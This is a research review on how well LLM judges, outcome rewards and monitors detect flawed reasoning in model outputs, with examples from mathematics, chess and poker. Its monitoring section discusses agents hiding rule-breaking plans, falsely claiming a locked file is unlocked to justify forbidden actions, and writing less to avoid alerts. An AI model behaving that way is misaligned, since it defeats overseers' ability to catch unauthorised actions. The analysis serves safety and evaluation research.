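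The stricter score is only as reliable as its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges on 720 correct solutions to competition and school problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. The judges were DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, a small model that CoT-Pass@k originally used. A program made four altered copies of each solution. Each judge read every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the share of solutions each judge accepted.

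| Change to the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle of the reasoning replaced | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer replaced | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Correct answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, but those are easy to catch because the answer contradicts the reasoning above it. When the same wrong number appeared throughout, both judges accepted the solution more often, even though more of it was wrong. They seem mainly to check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

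The number changed in the middle resembles the 98 chips in the constructed fold, because the program left all the later steps as they were. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient reader might call the change a slip, and they did not check by hand whether the later steps needed the number. But the judges' instructions were to report calculation errors even when the final answer was correct, and to approve only reasoning free of errors. The acceptance rates don't show whether the judges missed the changed numbers or noticed and excused them. Either way, a researcher could not use these verdicts to count misstatements.

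CoT-Pass@k can also hide errors that a judge does catch. At k = 64, it was on average 19.7 points lower than Pass@k for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points lower for a newer one. One reason is that the main judge approved 94.8 percent of the newer models' solutions with correct answers, up from 61.6 percent. Another is that a problem counts in full if the judge approves one of the 64 attempts, so a model that answers correctly 40 times still gets full credit when the judge rejects 39 of those solutions.

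Adding more votes helps little if the judges make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a study of such judges, calls it "fallacy oversight" when a judge ignores errors in the steps and looks only at the result, and a panel of judges can share this flaw. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when the votes are correlated. If each of three judges is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time when their votes are independent, but only 81.6 percent when the correlation is 0.5. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, even when all three readings had to approve a solution, V4-Flash accepted 90 percent of the solutions with a changed number and 89 percent of the unaltered ones.

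Stronger models do better, at least on other kinds of flaws. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct mathematics solutions and made the reasoning invalid while keeping the answer, by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or substituting a circular argument. Nine models graded the solutions. GPT-5 noticed a flaw in 51.6 percent of them and Claude Fable 5 in 83.4 percent, although every model could solve at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. In a separate test on easier problems, 195 people noticed 74.5 percent of the flaws and solved 80.8 percent of the problems.

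Some of the models' failures are debatable. In one example, GPT-6 Astra graded a solution to a problem about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution is full of invented principles, and the model gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the solution with an equation it did not contain. But the solution does state the equation in words, saying that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make up the set of 60.

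### Does knowing the answer help a judge?

If judges overlook errors because they are unsure of the answer, giving them the answer should help. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested this in a pilot study with four fairly small models, two from OpenAI and one each from DeepSeek and Google. Each model judged the steps of 600 solutions twice, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Of these solutions, 200 had redundant steps, 200 had invalid steps, and 200 had problems such as missing conditions.

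The answer made no statistically significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and error type. The exception was DeepSeek on redundant steps, where the improvement was tiny. The share of solutions in which a model correctly identified the first error rose by only about one percentage point for three models and fell by about the same amount for the fourth.

This fits what Yeadon and colleagues found in physics, where knowing the answer helped monitors flag solutions that reached a wrong answer, but not those that reached the correct one through a false step. A judge who knows the answer can tell that a solution with a different answer contains an error, but still has to find the faulty step. When the solution's answer is correct, comparing answers gives the judge no sign that a step is false.

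Ling and colleagues also had the models write their own solutions with and without the answer. With the answer, all four models scored slightly lower on an automatic measure of reasoning quality on grade-school mathematics. Scores rose on a reading-comprehension test, but the measure compared the reasoning with text that contained the correct option, so a model could score better by repeating that option. Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from the structure of the reasoning rather than uncertainty about the answer. The evidence for this is weak, because a model can be given an answer and still not know how to derive it.

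### Training on outcomes alone

In much current training, a program checks only the model's final answer and rewards the response if that answer is correct. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, including any errors in them. One common method, GRPO, generates several responses to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Responses in the group that reach the correct answer are therefore reinforced equally, even if some contain mistakes in their reasoning.

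Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem in a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons soundly, and ε the probability that unsound reasoning reaches the correct answer anyway. If sound reasoning always reaches the correct answer, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α),

counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With α = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the model earns 0.73 on average, and about 4 percent of the rewarded responses are unsound. In poker, where a model chooses among only a few actions, ε could easily be 0.5. The average would then be 0.85, and about 18 percent of the rewarded responses would be unsound.

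The formula also shows why outcome rewards often work. For any fixed ε below 1, the reward rises as reasoning becomes sounder. But the model can also increase its reward by finding unsound methods that reach the correct answer more often, which raises ε.

On average, training neither favours nor discourages a misstatement that the model doesn't use. For example, if a poker model folds seven-two whether it writes 98 chips or 198, both texts earn the same reward.

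Evidence from chess suggests that outcome rewards can make a model's written claims worse while its moves improve. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B to analyse positions in a fixed format, listing several possible moves and a chance of winning for each. This let a program extract the claims and compare them with a chess engine's analysis. They then trained one version further with rewards only for following the format and choosing the best move, and another with additional rewards for accurate claims.

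| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chosen move had the highest stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for moves | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for moves and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled the share of correct moves, but it made the stated chances of winning less accurate. In over a quarter of positions, the model also chose a move that its own analysis ranked below another. Rewarding accurate claims prevented both problems without making the moves worse.

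A chance of winning is an estimate, so these errors are more like misjudging equity than misreading a stack. The same method would be easier to apply to stacks and pots, because a program can read the true values from the game log. The reward for claims is a weighted average of the scores for each type of claim, and Kim and colleagues gave more weight to the types the model still got wrong most often. In poker, that would shift training towards pot sizes once the model had learned to state its cards correctly.

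### Combining rewards for steps and answers

Most problems have no engine that can check each step. For these, researchers can train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Its scores are more informative than a check of the answer alone, but *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the reward model can be biased and that the model being trained can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

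When Ye and colleagues added the average step score directly to the reward for a correct answer, responses grew much longer, with repetitive steps that raised the average. Accuracy fell below the level reached by training on answers alone.

Their own method, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which responses to train on:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and a program checks the answers.
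2. A process reward model scores every step, and the program averages the scores for each response. It penalises correct responses that have only one step or at least 30.
3. The program ranks correct and incorrect responses separately and keeps four, with the two groups as equal in number as possible.
4. Among the correct responses, it keeps those with the highest step scores. Among the incorrect ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores.
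5. The model then trains on these four responses, with rewards based only on the answers.

For example, if six of the eight responses are correct, the program keeps both incorrect responses and the two correct ones with the best steps.

Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude review 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28 percent of the responses with correct answers. Discarding the half of these correct responses with the lowest step scores removed 65.88 percent of the flawed ones, only moderately better than the 50 percent or so that discarding half at random would remove. The share of flawed responses among the correct ones fell from 26 to about 18 percent, and Claude found no flaw in nearly two-thirds of the discarded responses.

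Claude found flaws in 6 percent of the correct responses from the model trained with PROF and in 8 percent of those from the model trained on answers alone. PROF also raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 49.9 to as much as 51.7 percent. The difference in flaw rates is small, and Claude may have missed flaws in both groups, as the judges in the CoT-Pass@k audit did.

The 8 percent rate is far below the original model's 26 percent, which is surprising because training on answers alone was supposed to reinforce flawed reasoning. The figures come from different sets of problems, so part of the drop may have other causes. But they are no evidence that outcome rewards made flawed reasoning more common in mathematics, whereas in chess those rewards clearly made the written claims worse. The two subjects may differ because a mathematics answer often depends on every step, while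 a model can find a good chess move without accurately estimating the chance of winning.

### Monitoring what a model writes

Errors in the reasoning also affect the monitoring of models while they work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose having monitors read models' chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave. They expect monitors to miss some misbehaviour, so they recommend the method only as an addition to other safeguards. They also warn that it may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions could affect it.

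The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies so that software or a person can step in. A misread number is a mistake, but if it is harmless, it doesn't need the same response as an unauthorised action.

Part of the problem is that harmless errors can far outnumber the cases a monitor most needs to catch. Suppose an AI agent makes 100,000 decisions. In 2,000 of them it misstates a fact without consequence, and in 10 others its reasoning includes a plan to break a rule. A monitor that flags all of these cases and nothing else produces 2,010 alerts, of which only about one in 200 involves such a plan. A reviewer who reads 100 alerts a day will see one of these plans every two days on average. After weeks of reading mostly harmless errors, the reviewer may start to skim and could dismiss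 an alert that matters.

Real monitors also raise false alarms about correct reasoning. In the physics study, monitors that didn't have the answer flagged about a third of the sound solutions. Making a monitor less sensitive can cause it to miss real cases. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, it revised it several times to reduce false alarms and treated the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

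Checking whether an error could have changed the action would reduce the number of alerts. In poker, a program could calculate pot odds from both the stated and the true pot, and alert a reviewer only if the two results lead to different actions. If the actions differed in a fifth of the 2,000 harmless cases, the total would drop from 2,010 alerts to 410. The program would log the other errors so that reviewers could still see a sudden increase in misread pots.

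Some misstatements are unsafe to filter out this way. An agent that writes "this file is unlocked" about a locked file has given itself a reason to do something forbidden. A monitor should therefore always report false claims about permissions, even if the agent then leaves the file alone. Developers also should not simply train a model to produce fewer alerts, because it could do so by writing less about the facts it uses.

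Monitoring also depends on models writing down what matters. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of models before release.

### Are harmless errors just noise?

Errors in a model's text may not matter if its actions are good. A poker player wins or loses chips through actions, which a program can measure directly. *VeriGate* supports part of this argument, stating that rewards based on outcomes are reliable and hard to exploit when the check is trustworthy. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* adds that flawed reasoning does not imply a wrong answer, so a grader who rejected every solution with a false step would reject some correct answers. Neither paper claims that reasoning errors never matter, and *VeriGate* is itself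 an attempt to add feedback on individual steps.

Treating these errors as noise is a problem because an error that is harmless in one poker hand can be harmful in the next. Misreading the pot matters only when the hand's equity is near the calling threshold, and a short test might not include such a hand. Outside games, there is often no solver to show whether an action was good, and the reasoning may be the only thing a person can check before the action takes effect. Ling and colleagues note that developers train models on other models' reasoning and use it to annotate datasets, so an initially harmless error could spread.

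### Is the text an unreliable account of the decision?

A more worrying interpretation is that a false statement leaves the action unchanged because the action never depended on the text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token, which is a word or part of a word, and measured how likely the model then was to give its eventual answer. Their score for the causal importance of reasoning is

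CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where T is the number of tokens, pₖ is the probability of the eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full reasoning. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If a poker model gives folding a probability of 95 percent from the first word of its reasoning to the last, its CIR is 0, whatever it writes about the pot.

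Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also measured whether another model, given only the reasoning, could reach the same answer as when it was also given the question. This score fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both scores ended low, the model generally did just as well when trained to answer without reasoning.

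But a harmless error is not by itself evidence that the text had no influence. A model can rely entirely on a misread pot and still be right to call. Its text would then accurately describe a decision based on a false belief. The results from Yu and colleagues also come mainly from small models and include many tasks that the models could solve without reasoning. Both scores rose reliably on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. Adding rewards for the two scores raised them without lowering accuracy, so training on outcomes need not produce reasoning that the model ignores.

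### Accuracy as a separate score

Kim and colleagues treat reasoning quality as something to measure and reward alongside the outcome. With separate scores, evaluators don't have to decide in advance whether the errors are harmless. The chess results are a good argument for scoring both, because a benchmark that scored only the moves would have rated two versions of the model almost equally, although one estimated its chances of winning far less accurately. Separate scores also make sense in poker, since the model with the highest factual accuracy in *Poker Arena* lost chips.

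However, a separate accuracy score could make a model look more trustworthy than it is. A poker model could learn to copy the pot and its stack from the prompt without using either number to choose its action. The agreement between moves and stated chances of winning in the chess experiment doesn't rule this out, because a model can choose a move first and then give it the highest chance. Accurate claims help a reader follow the game, but to show that they influenced the action, an experiment has to change them and see whether the action changes.

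### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark can report factual accuracy without assuming that it explains the actions. It needs three main results: how often checkable statements are false, how good the actions are when the reasoning does and doesn't contain a false statement, and how much correcting the statement changes the actions. The table shows invented results for two poker models that each made 10,000 decisions. Losses are measured in big blinds, relative to a solver's best action.

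| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable statements | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| False statements | 600 (2.0%) | 200 (4.0%) |
| Decisions with a false statement | 550 (5.5%) | 200 (2.0%) |
| Average loss without a false statement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average loss in similar decisions with one | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Average loss after correcting it | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Model A has more decisions with errors, but only because it writes six times as many checkable statements. Correcting all of its errors would save only about 5.5 big blinds over the 10,000 decisions, while correcting model B's, which are fewer in total, would save about 90. The comparison suggests that most of model B's extra loss comes from its errors. The remaining 0.05 big blinds per decision may come from harder hands.

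The benchmark should break down results by type of statement, because a misread stack and a misread card can have very different effects. It should also report how much more often the action changes after a correction than in a rerun without one. Closed models should be listed separately, because researchers have to correct them with a reminder in the prompt.

A benchmark that uses a language model to help find errors should include that model's results on planted errors. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend this check for any score that relies on a judge, and they recommend publishing the score alongside one calculated without the judge. In their study, the planted-error test used about a sixth as many judge tokens as the main comparison of models, so token use is not a good reason to leave it out.

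They also advise repeating the measurement with different limits on reasoning length. When they raised the limit for one model on an English mathematics competition, its Pass@64 rose from 40.0 to 96.7 percent, but the judge still made no difference to the score. A tight limit in a poker benchmark could likewise make a model that ran out of space look like one that plays badly, so the published results should include the limit and the number of decisions in which the model reached it.
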